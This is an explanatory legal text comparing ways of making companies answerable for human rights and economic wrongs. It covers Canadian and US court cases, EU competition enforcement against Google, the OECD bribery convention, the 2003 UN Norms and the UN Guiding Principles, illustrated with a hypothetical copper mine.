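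A Canadian court strikes out a claim before trial only if it is "plain and obvious" that the claim cannot succeed. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court of Canada let the workers' claims against Nevsun under customary international law proceed. Justice Rosalie Abella, for the majority, reasoned that custom enters Canadian law automatically unless legislation conflicts with it, and that some of its norms already apply to private persons. It was therefore not plain and obvious that custom excludes companies from liability. The burden was on Nevsun to show that the workers clearly had no case, whereas the plaintiffs in Kiobel had lost in New York because they had to prove a universal norm of corporate liability and could not.

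Justices Russell Brown and Malcolm Rowe, with whom two colleagues agreed on this point, thought the majority had avoided the issue. They argued that whether custom makes companies liable is a question of law, so the Court could answer it without hearing witnesses. They concluded that custom does not make companies liable. They found no general state practice of holding companies liable under custom, and they thought a customary prohibition does not by itself give victims a right to damages.

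The parties in *Nevsun* settled on confidential terms later in 2020, so no trial judge decided whether the company had breached international law, or whether it could have. The case therefore establishes only that such a claim is arguable in Canada. Because the decisions of national courts count as state practice, it is also a small piece of evidence that custom may be moving towards corporate liability, though a final judgment against the company would have been much stronger evidence.

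### A verdict under Swiss law

In October 2025 a federal jury in New York ordered BNP Paribas, a French bank, to pay more than $20 million to three Sudanese refugees. The refugees argued that the bank had helped Sudan sell its exports for dollars despite American sanctions, which gave Omar al-Bashir's government the money for a campaign of killing, torture and expulsion. The trial judge applied Swiss law because the bank had handled much of the business in Geneva. The jurors had to decide whether the bank was liable under Swiss rules on contributing to another person's wrong, so the refugees did not need to show that customary international law binds companies. The bank said that the verdict distorted Swiss law and announced an appeal.

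The refugees persuaded a jury to hold a company liable for its part in a government's atrocities, which neither the Ogoni nor the Falun Gong plaintiffs ever had the chance to do. The refugees had that chance because they relied on national law, but this also made the bank's duty depend on the judge's choice of Swiss law. The same financing might have been lawful under another country's law. A direct obligation under international law would not have depended on which country's law the judge chose.

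## Treaties that bind companies directly, and treaties that make states do it

Companies that fix prices across Europe breach a treaty, regardless of any one country's statutes. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two main founding treaties, imposes two prohibitions directly on "undertakings", its word for businesses of any legal form. Article 101 forbids agreements between undertakings that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. Article 102 forbids undertakings from abusing a dominant position. Unlike the customary norms in *Kiobel* and *Nevsun*, both articles have a permanent enforcer.

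In the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, states chose the indirect method for dealing with companies that bribe foreign officials. The direct and indirect systems have both operated for more than twenty-five years and produced very large penalties, which makes it possible to compare how they work in practice.

### From coal and steel to Regulation 1/2003

The direct method is older than the EU. In 1951 Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community. The treaty prohibited coal and steel firms from making agreements that restricted competition, and it let the High Authority, an executive body independent of the six governments, fine those that did. The governments had a practical reason to accept this, since a common market would do little for France if German producers in the Ruhr could go back to dividing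 up customers among themselves.

The Treaty of Rome (1957) extended the rules on competition to most of the economy but left the details of enforcement for later. The member governments set these out in 1962 in Regulation 17, which let the European Commission, the Community's executive, inspect companies' premises and fine them up to a tenth of their annual turnover. Regulation 1/2003, which replaced it in May 2004, kept the limit on fines and gave national competition authorities and courts the power to apply the treaty's competition rules in full alongside the Commission. A national court may not contradict a Commission decision about the same conduct.

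The word "undertaking" also removes much of the difficulty that separate corporate personality causes elsewhere. EU judges treat a parent and a subsidiary it controls as one undertaking, and presume control where the parent owns all the shares. If Tarrow Local joined a cartel of copper producers in Europe, the Commission could hold Tarrow Mining liable for the fine too, without proving that anyone at headquarters knew of the cartel.

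### Google Shopping

The Commission opened formal proceedings against Google in November 2010 and sent the company its objections about shopping searches in April 2015. Google ran a service that compared prices in online shops, and competing services depended on Google's search engine for visitors. SCL's *Google fined 2.4bn euros for preferring its own comparison shopping service* (2024) reports the Commission's finding that Google's general search pages favoured its own service over its competitors in 13 countries of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

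The Commission announced the fine on 27 June 2017. PPC Land's *EU court upholds €2.4 billion fine against Google* gives the amount as €2,424,495,000, then the largest fine the EU had imposed in a competition case. Alphabet was jointly liable for only €523,518,000 of this because it became Google's parent in 2015, after the conduct had begun.

Google and Alphabet appealed to the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, which largely upheld the decision on 10 November 2021 and left the fine unchanged. The higher court dismissed their second appeal on 10 September 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024). That was more than seven years after the fine and almost fourteen years after proceedings opened.

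A Google spokesperson told Euronews (2024) that the company had changed its service in 2017 to comply with the decision, and that the changes had since brought billions of clicks to more than 800 comparison services. This is Google's own account, but it suggests that the order to stop had an effect well before the fine became final. By then, the company could easily afford the fine. TechCentral.ie's *European court* (2024) reports that Alphabet made a net profit of $23.6 billion in its latest quarter, which means it was earning the amount of the fine roughly every ten days.

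The Commission had power over Google because the company did business in Europe. The Commission did not need the consent of Google's home state, the United States, which is not a party to the EU treaties.

### What the direct method depends on

The member states had to give up a good deal of control. A government that objects to a Commission decision against one of its own large companies cannot veto it and has to go to court. Vázquez expects states to resist this kind of loss of control.

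The system also needs an enforcer that exists before anyone complains. The Commission has permanent staff, powers of inspection and enough money to pursue a case for fourteen years against one of the richest companies in the world. A court that only hears claims would leave victims to investigate and sue on their own, which the people shot by Tarrow Local's guards could hardly have done.

The Commission has no bailiffs, so it relies on national legal systems to collect its fines. The treaty makes these fines enforceable in every member state through that state's civil procedure, and national authorities may check only that the decision is authentic. The fines go to the EU budget, but businesses and consumers who have lost money can sue for damages in national courts and rely on the Commission's finding that the company broke the rules.

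Finally, the company must have something to lose in the territory. Google has subsidiaries, customers and a large income in Europe. Several poorer mining countries could copy the form of Article 102 into a treaty about armed guards, but most of Tarrow Mining's money would be in its home state. They would still have some leverage over the company, since it cannot move a copper mine abroad, but that leverage would weaken as the ore ran out.

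### Whether the EU is too unusual to count

Many international lawyers would discount this example because the EU has an elected parliament, courts with compulsory jurisdiction over companies and governments, and law that prevails over national statutes. The Court of Justice has treated EU law as a distinct legal order since the 1960s. On this view, Article 102 is more like a federal statute than a treaty obligation, and it is weak evidence of what states would accept at the United Nations.

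The history does not fully support the objection. In 1951 the six governments let the High Authority fine companies, although there was no directly elected European parliament and no judge had yet held that Community law prevailed over national law. So neither can have been a precondition for placing duties on companies.

EU membership is not necessary either, since Norway was one of the 13 countries in the Google decision and has never joined. Norway takes part through the Agreement on the European Economic Area, a treaty that repeats the two prohibitions and lets a separate body fine companies for breaking them in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The United Kingdom, another of the 13, left the EU in 2020 by using an exit clause in the EU's treaties, an option that provinces of a federation do not usually have.

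But in return, all these states gained access to a common market on terms that also bound their competitors. A human rights treaty offers a government no comparable reward for letting an outside body fine its companies. The six founders were also neighbours, and they began with two industries, though the EU has since regulated companies directly in other fields, as in its AI Act. The EU example is therefore good evidence that a small group of states with a market to offer can bind companies directly on a defined subject, but not that nearly two hundred states would do the same for human rights in general.

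### The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention

According to Transparency International's *OECD Anti-Bribery Convention at 25*, before 1997 most major exporting countries did not punish their companies for bribing officials abroad, and many let them deduct the bribes from their taxable income. The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, in force since February 1999, requires its parties to make such bribery a crime.

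Article 2 leaves states discretion over the liability of companies, and they have used it differently. Australia created an offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery in 2024. Germany and Italy treat a company's liability as administrative but impose it in criminal proceedings. Brazil does not hold companies criminally liable for bribery, but its authorities can punish them through administrative or civil proceedings. If Tarrow Mining paid a minister in the host state for its mining licence, its exact duty and the kind of trial it might face would depend on where it had its seat.

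The parties check one another's performance through the Working Group on Bribery, to which they all belong. According to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*, reviewers visit each country, hear from officials, companies, academics and campaigners, and publish a report with recommendations. The group adopts its reports by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block criticism of itself. If a party still fails to carry out the Convention, the group can issue a press release or send a delegation to talk to the government.

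The OECD Working Group on Bribery's *Public Summary Record* (2025) for March 2025 gives examples of this pressure. Members judged Poland's reform plan insufficient, noted with concern that Mexico had no investigations of foreign bribery, and agreed to write to ministers in Norway and Spain. Denmark apologised for submitting its reports late, but the group still invited the Danish ambassador to its next meeting. This pressure seems to embarrass governments, but it costs them no money, and the group has no power over companies.

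According to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026), by the end of 2024 the parties had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 people and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, and had imposed another 201 sanctions in administrative and civil proceedings. Sixteen of the 46 parties had never reported a sanction of any kind. The OECD's 2022 breakdown by country covers criminal cases up to the end of 2021.

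| Party | Companies sanctioned | People sanctioned | Share of world exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 155 | 122 | 9.0% |
| France | 23 | 23 | 3.2% |
| United Kingdom | 16 | 25 | 3.1% |
| Germany | 12 | 354 | 7.3% |
| Switzerland | 12 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Italy | 9 | 19 | 2.5% |
| South Korea | 9 | 25 | 2.7% |
| Netherlands | 9 | 2 | 3.1% |
| The other 36 parties | 19 | 103 | 31.0% |
| Total | 264 | 687 | 64.0% |

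The counts are not strictly comparable because the German figure for people includes cases that prosecutors closed in return for a payment, and some of those cases were for related offences. Even so, the United States accounts for 59 per cent of the companies, while 36 parties that together have almost a third of world exports account for 7 per cent of them.

The American figure also makes the Convention look more effective than it has been. The United States banned foreign bribery in its Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, twenty years before the Convention, and would probably have brought many of these cases without it. The 109 companies that the other parties sanctioned are a fairer measure of what the treaty added, since most of those states had not prosecuted foreign bribery before. This is a real but modest change for 43 countries over nearly 23 years.

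From 2022 to 2024 the parties sanctioned another 51 companies, or 17 a year, up from an average of 11 or 12 a year before that. The OECD thinks prosecutors are making wider use of settlements, in which a company typically pays and promises reforms without a full trial. Countries also settle jointly with the same company. The OECD's *How countries are joining forces to tackle cross-border corruption* (2026) estimates that these joint settlements have led to more than $33.7 billion in sanctions and confiscated money, with 12 jurisdictions taking part so far.

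### The American pause of 2025

On 10 February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a pause in enforcement of the 1977 Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA). Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) reports that the pause was meant to last 180 days and that the Justice Department in effect lifted it on 9 June by issuing new guidelines. Under these guidelines, according to McBride's *The State Of FCPA Enforcement*, prosecutors should prioritise cases that involve drug cartels and other transnational criminal organisations, harm to identifiable American companies, national security, or serious misconduct such as large bribes and concealment.

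WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026) counts seven Justice Department actions under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 2025, only two of them against companies. That was the lowest level of activity since the law firm began counting in 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which brings civil cases under the same statute, brought none. Enforcement often slows when a new administration takes office, as WilmerHale acknowledges, but in 2025 it stayed low all year.

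Unfinished cases may matter more than new ones. Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Trump Administration's Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2025) cites press reports, based on unnamed sources, that the US Justice Department dropped or planned to drop about half of the investigations it had inherited. The government has published no figure.

Some enforcement continued. Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026) cites the first indictment of a corporation under the statute in 15 years. In July 2026 Scoular, an American company, agreed to pay more than $10 million over bribes to Mexican officials who inspected its shipments. The case closely matched the new priorities because some of the bribe money had reached people connected with cartels. McBride found no other corporate action dated 2026 on the Justice Department's list, which the department had last updated in July.

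The American policy is hard to reconcile with Article 5 of the Convention, which provides that investigation and prosecution "shall not be influenced by considerations of national economic interest". The title of Trump's order gives "American Economic and National Security" as its purpose. The administration could reply that Article 5 also leaves prosecution to each party's own rules, and that every prosecutor must choose among cases. No court has the power to settle the question. When the United States explained the order to the Working Group in March 2025, other parties voiced concern, and the group asked it to report again in June.

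The statute remained in force throughout, so American companies still had a legal duty not to bribe foreign officials. But the duty was weaker in practice, because the government that enforced it most had decided to enforce it less. Other countries can make up for some of the lost enforcement. The summer edition of Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) reports that Britain's Serious Fraud Office reached its first settlement of this kind in several years. The EU has adopted a directive that, according to Stoller's *One Door Closes, Another Opens* (2026), provides for fines on companies of up to 5 per cent of worldwide turnover. The directive binds companies only indirectly, because each member state has to pass a law to carry it out.

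### Liability clauses in UN treaties

Later UN treaties have followed the pattern of Article 2. The UN Convention against Corruption, adopted in 2003, requires each party to make companies liable for taking part in corruption offences, as far as its own legal principles permit. The liability may be criminal, civil or administrative. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, adopted in 2024, contains a very similar clause for the offences it covers. The liability article of the draft treaty on business and human rights also addresses states.

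The weakest version is in the International Law Commission's draft articles on crimes against humanity, which states are now turning into a treaty. The draft requires each state to establish the liability of companies, but only where appropriate and subject to its national law. A government whose law does not recognise corporate crime could change nothing and claim to have complied. The clause would still be new, since neither the Genocide Convention nor the Rome Statute requires states to make companies liable.

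That treaty is several years away. Governments held a first preparatory session in January 2026 and had until 30 April to propose amendments. The United Nations has scheduled a second session for 12 to 15 April 2027. The conference to negotiate the final text will meet for three weeks in 2028 and again in 2029, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*. States would then have to ratify the treaty.

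International Law Blog's *The collective dimension of the obligation to prevent crimes against humanity* (2026) reports that some proposed amendments would create a body to monitor how states carry out the treaty. Such a body would matter a good deal for the clause on companies, which is so loose that states could easily forget it if nobody asked them about it. The OECD's reviewers can at least ask a government in public why it has never punished a company.

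The table compares the two methods as they work in competition and bribery law.

| | Direct: EU competition law | Indirect: OECD Anti-Bribery Convention |
|---|---|---|
| State consent | States consent on joining and cannot withhold consent in a particular case | States consent on joining, but must also pass a law and choose to enforce it |
| Enforcer | The European Commission, with national authorities and courts | Each state's own authorities; the Working Group reviews states only |
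| Sanction | Fines on the company of up to 10% of turnover, and orders to stop | Whatever national law provides for the company; public criticism for the state |
| Weak point | Few states will cede this much power, and the company needs assets within reach | A government can stop enforcing, or never start |

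## The 2003 UN Norms: binding duties written for companies

The UN first tried to write rules for multinational companies in the 1970s. At the urging of developing countries, it set up a Centre for Transnational Corporations and began work on a code of conduct. Kinley and Chambers (2006) write in *The UN Human Rights Norms for Corporations* that the code dealt mainly with host governments' wish for foreign investors to obey local law, follow the country's economic policies and stay out of its domestic affairs.

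Developed countries, as the home states of most multinationals, had little reason to accept a code that chiefly served host countries. As the Cold War ended, host countries also lost interest, because they needed to attract foreign companies and were deregulating to do so. Kinley and Chambers date the end of the project to 1990. It left behind only voluntary standards, such as the OECD's 1976 guidelines and the International Labour Organization's 1977 declaration on labour.

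### Drafting by experts

The Norms came from the Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights, a group of 26 independent experts nominated by their countries, and no government negotiated them. The Sub-Commission served as a think tank for the Commission on Human Rights, a political body in which states voted. In 1998 it formed a five-member working group to study transnational corporations, and a year later the group asked David Weissbrodt, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, to draft a code.

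*Norms on the Responsibilities of Transnational Corporations and Other Business Enterprises* (Weissbrodt and Kruger, 2003) describes several rounds of redrafting after meetings with companies, unions, scholars and campaigners. The Sub-Commission unanimously approved the final draft on 13 August 2003.

Experts often write the first draft of a UN human rights instrument, and states then decide what to do with it. The experts on the Sub-Commission set up a complaints procedure for the Norms before any state had agreed to them. Their resolution asked the working group to start receiving information about companies that fell short of the Norms, invite each company to respond, and send the company comments and recommendations.

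### What the Norms required

The opening paragraph of the United Nations' *Norms on the Responsibilities of Transnational Corporations and Other Business Enterprises* (2003) leaves states with the primary responsibility for human rights. It then obliges companies, within their "spheres of activity and influence", to "promote, secure the fulfilment of, respect, ensure respect of and protect human rights". Paragraphs 2 to 14 set out specific duties under this obligation, and the main ones are listed below.

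| Subject | What a company had to do |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | Ensure equal opportunity and treatment |
| Grave abuses | Neither engage in nor benefit from international crimes, torture, forced labour and similar acts |
| Security | Keep its security arrangements within international human rights norms as well as local law |
| Workers | Provide a safe workplace, pay enough for a family's adequate standard of living, and allow collective bargaining |
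| Corruption | Neither offer nor accept bribes |
| Social and civil rights | Respect them and contribute to their realisation, including the rights to water, health, housing and education |
| Consumers | Ensure that products are safe, and sell nothing "harmful or potentially harmful" |
| Environment | Follow national law and international agreements, and contribute to sustainable development |

These duties differ greatly in precision. A judge could apply the security duty to Tarrow Local's guards without much trouble, but the consumer duty is so broad that, read literally, it would forbid the sale of kitchen knives.

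The Norms covered every business, whether or not it operated abroad. The drafters feared that companies would disguise their foreign connections to escape a narrower rule, and that large national firms would undercut competitors who had to obey it. The working group did not want to burden small businesses such as corner bakeries, so it focused implementation on larger firms and those linked to transnational companies.

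The Norms required companies to adopt internal rules that complied with them, report on their progress and write the Norms into contracts with suppliers. An official commentary added that if a supplier broke the Norms and would not reform, the company had to stop doing business with it. Paragraph 16 subjected companies to monitoring by UN and other bodies "already in existence or yet to be created". Under paragraph 18, companies owed "prompt, effective and adequate reparation" to anyone harmed by a breach, and national courts or international tribunals were to apply the Norms. Under these terms, the villagers at Tarrow's gate would have had a claim against the company itself, but the Norms created no tribunal to hear it, and a court would have needed another legal basis for treating the text as law.

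### "Sphere of influence" at the copper mine

Neither the Norms nor the commentary defined "sphere of influence". People who worked on corporate social responsibility knew the phrase, but Kinley and Chambers did not find it in any other human rights instrument.

In the original mine example the phrase makes no difference, because guarding the mine is Tarrow Local's own activity. Suppose instead that the manager, alarmed by the crowd, telephones the district police commander, and police officers shoot the villagers. The company has no authority over the police. However, it lends them trucks, it pays more tax than anyone else in the district, and the commander usually does what the manager asks. Whether Tarrow Local had a duty to protect the villagers from the police depends on what "influence" means:

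- If it means control, the police are outside the company's sphere.
- If it means leverage, the manager had to use his standing with the commander to prevent the shooting, perhaps by threatening to take back the trucks.
- If it means any ability to make a difference, the company might also have to pay for police training or lobby the government for reform.

A judge could not tell from the text which reading to choose. Ruggie's case-law searches found no legal definition of the phrase, and nothing close to one except for fairly direct relationships, such as that between a principal and an agent. This supports reading the phrase as control, but a duty limited to people the company controls would miss many of the cases that worried the drafters. The widest reading excludes nothing because, as two business federations pointed out, nobody can produce an effect beyond their own influence.

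Weissbrodt and Kruger considered the flexibility an advantage because larger companies, which usually have more influence, would have greater responsibilities than small ones. That is reasonable as a moral principle, but it doesn't specify how much greater Tarrow Mining's responsibilities are than Tarrow Local's. It might also reward a company for avoiding involvement in the local community, since building clinics and getting to know local officials would enlarge a mine's sphere of influence.

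The commentary contained a more usable test. It required companies to use due diligence to ensure that they did not contribute to abuses, or benefit from abuses of which they "were aware or ought to have been aware". A court could ask whether the telephone call and the trucks contributed to the shooting, and whether the manager knew that these officers had fired on crowds before. Courts are used to such questions about conduct and knowledge, and could answer them without measuring anyone's influence.

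### The reception and the 2004 decision

The International Organisation of Employers (IOE) and the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) lobbied governments to reject the Norms. IOE and ICC (2004) argued that only states have human rights obligations, so a company can break a national law but cannot violate human rights. They called the Norms extremely vague and warned of "privatization", meaning that companies would take over decisions that belong to governments.

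One of their hypothetical cases resembles the Tarrow example. A mining company under attack from armed groups sets up a security force, people die in the fighting, and the company argues that the Norms obliged it to protect its employees' right to life. This defence would probably fail if the dead were unarmed villagers, because the Norms also required security arrangements to observe human rights. In another case, which is harder to dismiss, a tyre company forbids its workers to smoke at home if children live there, and says that it is securing the children's right to health. The Norms do not explain how an employer should weigh a child's health against a worker's privacy.

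The Confederation of British Industry objected to holding companies liable for what others did. Kinley and Chambers quote one of its staff, who imagined a government killing people at a demonstration against a company's product and concluded, "The company would be seen as complicit."

Businesses disagreed about the Norms, and a group of companies that included Barclays, Gap and Hewlett-Packard offered to try them out in their own operations. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Oxfam supported the Norms, and 194 organisations joined a statement asking the Commission on Human Rights not to undermine the text before everyone had time to study it. According to Kinley and Chambers, the statement largely left the federations' legal arguments unanswered.

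The Commission took up the Norms on 20 April 2004. In its decision (United Nations, 2004), it said the draft contained "useful elements and ideas" and asked for a report on all existing standards for business. It also recommended that the Economic and Social Council, its parent body, affirm that the Commission had not requested the draft and that, "as a draft proposal", it "has no legal standing". The Sub-Commission was not to monitor anyone's compliance with the Norms.

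The statement about legal standing was correct but changed nothing, since an expert draft never binds anyone. It also left open whether states should adopt such duties later. The ban on monitoring did more damage because it stopped the complaints procedure, the only part of the scheme that could have started without states' consent.

### Whether the duties had a basis in law

In 2005 the Commission asked for a special representative on business and human rights, and Ruggie took up the post in July. He examined the Norms in an interim report, United Nations (2006), and wrote that the exercise had become "engulfed by its own doctrinal excesses". His legal criticism was that supporters made two claims for the Norms that could not both be true:

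1. The Norms merely restate the international law that already applies to companies.
2. The Norms are not voluntary, so they bind companies directly across a broad range of human rights.

If the Norms only restate existing law, they can bind companies only where that law already does, which Ruggie thought was limited to, at most, certain war crimes and crimes against humanity. If the Norms bind companies directly, they contain a great deal of new law, which a group of experts had no power to make. In his view, the drafters had taken treaties addressed to states and simply asserted that many of the provisions now bound companies.

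Both claims appear in Weissbrodt and Kruger's article, published more than two years before Ruggie's report. The article also contains a partial answer to him. Weissbrodt and Kruger accept that the Norms are not a treaty, that governments had reached no consensus on the place of companies in international law, and that the text had started as soft law with "room to become more binding in the future". On this account, the Norms were a proposal in mandatory language, which is a legitimate thing for experts to write. But then "nonvoluntary" describes only the wording, and a company that ignored the Norms would have broken no law unless some other rule already bound it.

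Kinley and Chambers called Ruggie's dismissal of the Norms a backward step. They regarded the text as an imperfect draft but a workable first step towards an international framework, and thought it might one day become a treaty that "speaks to corporations but binds states". Such a treaty would bind companies only indirectly, so this defence keeps the content of the Norms but gives up the direct duties that made them unusual.

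In his 2014 paper, Deva answers with the moral argument from human dignity, about what the law ought to be. In support, he quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an old right can give rise to new duties when circumstances change. On this view, the growth of corporate power is the change that justifies new duties for companies. Ruggie could accept much of this, since he had written that direct duties might be desirable where host governments cannot or will not act. He insisted only that states had to create them.

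Ruggie was right about the law as it stood, and none of these replies shows otherwise. His criticism refutes the claim that the Norms already bound companies, but it is no reason for states to refuse to turn the Norms into a treaty.

### Dividing the work between states and companies

Ruggie also objected that the Norms had no principle for dividing duties between companies and states. They relied only on "sphere of influence", a phrase he traced to geopolitics. He wrote that companies are "specialized organs" of society and do not have a government's general role. The Norms sometimes required more of companies than of governments, because they held companies to treaties that some states had never ratified.

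Ruggie worried most about places where the government was weak. Suppose the district around Tarrow's mine has no clinic. The Norms oblige Tarrow Local to help realise the right to health, and it is the only organisation nearby with money. In practice the duty would pass to whoever could afford it. The government could then leave health care to the mine, and the villagers could not vote out its manager as they might a negligent minister. Ruggie feared that this would weaken efforts to make governments answer to their citizens.

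Weissbrodt and Kruger had foreseen part of this objection. They wrote that no company, however influential, can be asked to replace a government, and cited paragraph 19, under which nothing in the Norms reduces states' obligations. That clause keeps the government legally responsible for the missing clinic, but it does not settle how much Tarrow Local must contribute. Deva comes close to conceding the point when he writes that it would be naïve to apply human rights instruments made for states to business "off the shelf". He wants someone to work out what companies' obligations are.

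A committee could have fixed much of this by redrafting. It could have dropped the duty to "secure the fulfilment" of rights, listed the treaties that applied, and replaced "influence" with the commentary's test of contribution and knowledge. Redrafting would not have resolved the problem of the clinic, because no wording can settle who should pay for health care in a poor district until states have decided this among themselves.

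### Why nobody repaired the draft

The UN's human rights office recommended in February 2005 that the Commission keep the draft among the existing standards for further consideration. The resolution that created Ruggie's post two months later did not mention the Norms. Kinley and Chambers suggest that its sponsors left them out because of American opposition. The United States voted against the resolution anyway, complaining of "the anti-business agenda pursued by many in this organization". Australia also voted against it, as did South Africa, which thought the resolution too weak. Forty-nine states voted in favour.

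Lobbying by business clearly influenced governments, but it does not fully explain the 2004 decision. Britain proposed the decision on behalf of twelve other states, including Ethiopia, Ghana, Mexico and South Africa, and the Commission adopted it without a vote. Developing countries had wanted the code of conduct in the 1970s, yet none forced a vote to defend the Norms. This may be because the code protected the authority of host governments, whereas the Norms protected people, often against companies that those governments had invited in.

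Ruggie objected to continuing with the Norms partly for political reasons. He called them "a distraction" because the quarrel over them hid areas where companies, governments and campaigners might agree. Kinley and Chambers replied that any serious attempt to define companies' duties would cause as much controversy. Nowrot (2006), in *The 2006 Interim Report of the UN Special Representative on Human Rights*, regretted Ruggie's harsh language because it could give the false impression that he had sided with business. Ruggie still faced the problem that the drafters had failed to solve, because his mandate required him to clarify what "sphere of influence" and "complicity" meant for companies.

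## The UN Guiding Principles: a responsibility that is not a legal duty

In 2008, three years into his mandate, Ruggie proposed a framework in which states have a duty to protect people from abuse by companies, and companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. Under the framework, victims should also have access to a remedy, which states and companies both help to provide. The UN Human Rights Council, which had replaced the Commission two years earlier, welcomed the framework unanimously. According to a later United Nations report, neither body had taken a substantive policy position on business and human rights before.

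On 16 June 2011 the Council endorsed the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which set out the framework in 31 principles with commentary. Governments had not negotiated the text. *The Social Construction of the UN Guiding Principles* (Ruggie, 2017) describes how Ruggie prepared it through nearly 50 consultations, visits to company sites and pilot projects. An online draft received comments from 120 countries.

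### What states must do and companies should do

Under Principle 1, states "must protect" people against abuse by companies, because human rights law already obliges them to. Under Principle 11, companies "should respect human rights".

The state's duty is to take appropriate steps, so the host state does not breach it merely because Tarrow Local's guards shot someone. The home state gains no new duty to regulate its companies' activities abroad.

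The commentary on remedies describes the barriers that keep people like the villagers out of court. But Principle 26 only advises states to consider ways of reducing them, so no state has to open its courts. Under the Principles, companies should offer complaint procedures at their sites, but should not use them to keep people from suing.

### A responsibility based on a social norm

The commentary calls the corporate responsibility "a global standard of expected conduct". It applies wherever a company operates, even if the state neglects its own duty, and it goes beyond compliance with national law. It is separate from legal liability, which national law largely determines. Ruggie had criticised the drafters of the Norms for asserting duties that states had not created, so he could hardly have called this responsibility a duty under international law.

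Ruggie bases the responsibility on a social norm, a shared expectation about how particular actors should behave in given circumstances. His evidence that the norm exists is that the relevant actors acknowledge it, including companies in their public commitments. One of his examples is Shell in Nigeria, where a military tribunal sentenced the Ogoni leader Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight colleagues to death in 1995. Political leaders urged Shell to use its leverage, but Shell answered that getting involved with governments was not its role. It later rewrote its business principles to include support for fundamental human rights, and Ruggie concludes that a legal licence to operate had not been enough.

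This approach avoids the dispute over whether companies can hold duties under international law. Principle 12 refers companies to the Universal Declaration, the two main human rights covenants and the International Labour Organization's fundamental principles, but it uses them as a list of rights that companies can harm. According to Ruggie, this allowed China and the United States to endorse a text that cites treaties they had not ratified.

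*The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (United Nations, 2012), an interpretive guide, says the responsibility is not optional, because a company that fails to meet it can face legal, financial and reputational consequences. These consequences depend on regulators, lenders or customers choosing to impose them. A legal duty exists even if nobody enforces it, but it is hard to see how a social norm could still exist if nobody enforced or acknowledged it.

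The responsibility covers every internationally recognised right, which is more than the Norms listed. But it only requires companies to respect those rights, whereas the Norms also required them to help fulfil them. So Tarrow Local does not have to build the clinic that its district lacks, but it must not pollute the villagers' drinking water. The United Nations guide says that harm to human rights cannot be offset the way carbon emissions can, so building the clinic would not make up for the shooting.

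### Causing, contributing and being linked

The Norms relied on a company's "sphere of influence". Principle 13 instead makes a company's responsibility depend on how it is involved in the harm. At the copper mine, the three kinds of involvement might look like this:

- **Causing:** Guards employed by Tarrow Local shoot the villagers. The company should end the practice and help to provide a remedy.
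- **Contributing:** The manager calls the police and lends them trucks, and police officers shoot the villagers. Tarrow Local should stop contributing, use its leverage over the police to reduce any remaining harm, and help to provide a remedy.
- **Direct linkage:** A cable manufacturer in another country buys the mine's copper. It did nothing to bring about the shooting, but its product links it to the harm. It does not have to provide a remedy. It should use its leverage to prevent another shooting, and consider ending the relationship if it has no leverage and cannot gain any.

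Being a separate company does not exempt Tarrow Mining, because the responsibility applies to enterprises regardless of their structure. As the owner of Tarrow Local, it is at least directly linked to the shooting. If it had refused to pay for the guards' training, it would probably have contributed to it.

Influence still matters, but only for deciding what a company should do once it is involved in a harm. Tarrow Local is not responsible for every police shooting in the district just because the commander listens to its manager. This improves on the Norms, under which nobody could tell where a company's responsibility ended.

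The boundary between contribution and linkage is less clear. In one of the guide's examples, a buyer contributes to harm by changing an order at the last minute without adjusting the deadline or the price, which pushes its supplier to breach labour standards. In another, a clothing retailer's supplier breaks its contract by passing embroidery to children who work at home, and the retailer may only be linked to the harm. But if the retailer had paid so little that no adult would do the embroidery, it could plausibly have contributed, in which case it would owe the children a remedy. The company is the first to judge whether it contributed, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

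### Human rights due diligence, step by step

A company should first adopt a public human rights policy, approved at its most senior level. Principles 17 to 21 then describe human rights due diligence, the continuing process by which it finds, prevents and accounts for harm, and Principle 22 deals with remedy. For Tarrow Local, the steps would be roughly these:

1. **Assess the risks.** Before the mine opens, and again when tensions rise, the company works out whom it might harm and how. It should consult the villagers directly, in a language they understand.
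2. **Act on the findings.** The company gives someone the authority and the budget to deal with the problem. If the guards carry rifles and have no training in crowd control, that person might retrain or disarm them.
3. **Track the results.** The company checks whether the measures work, using suitable indicators and the villagers' own reports of how the guards behave.
4. **Communicate.** The company publishes enough information for outsiders to judge its response, without putting anyone at risk. Where the risk of severe harm exists, it should report formally.
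5. **Provide a remedy.** If the guards shoot someone anyway, the company helps to put things right, for example through compensation and an apology. Where the shooting may be a crime, it will typically have to cooperate with the courts.

A company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe, judged by its gravity, the number of people affected and whether it can be undone. A mining company, for example, would address the danger from its armed guards before the dust from its trucks.

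Human rights due diligence looks for threats to other people, even those that may cost the company very little, whereas ordinary risk management looks for threats to the company itself. The commentary warns companies not to assume that due diligence will automatically clear them of liability. The main weakness is that each company examines its own conduct. Independent verification can make its reports more credible, according to the commentary, but the Guiding Principles do not require it.

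### Whether consensus brought results

Ruggie suggests that broad agreement among governments, companies and campaigners can give an informal standard more support than many treaties have. He can point to considerable uptake of the Guiding Principles. The World Bank's private lending arm included parts of them in its conditions for borrowers, and a Chinese industry body recommended that mining companies observe them throughout their projects abroad.

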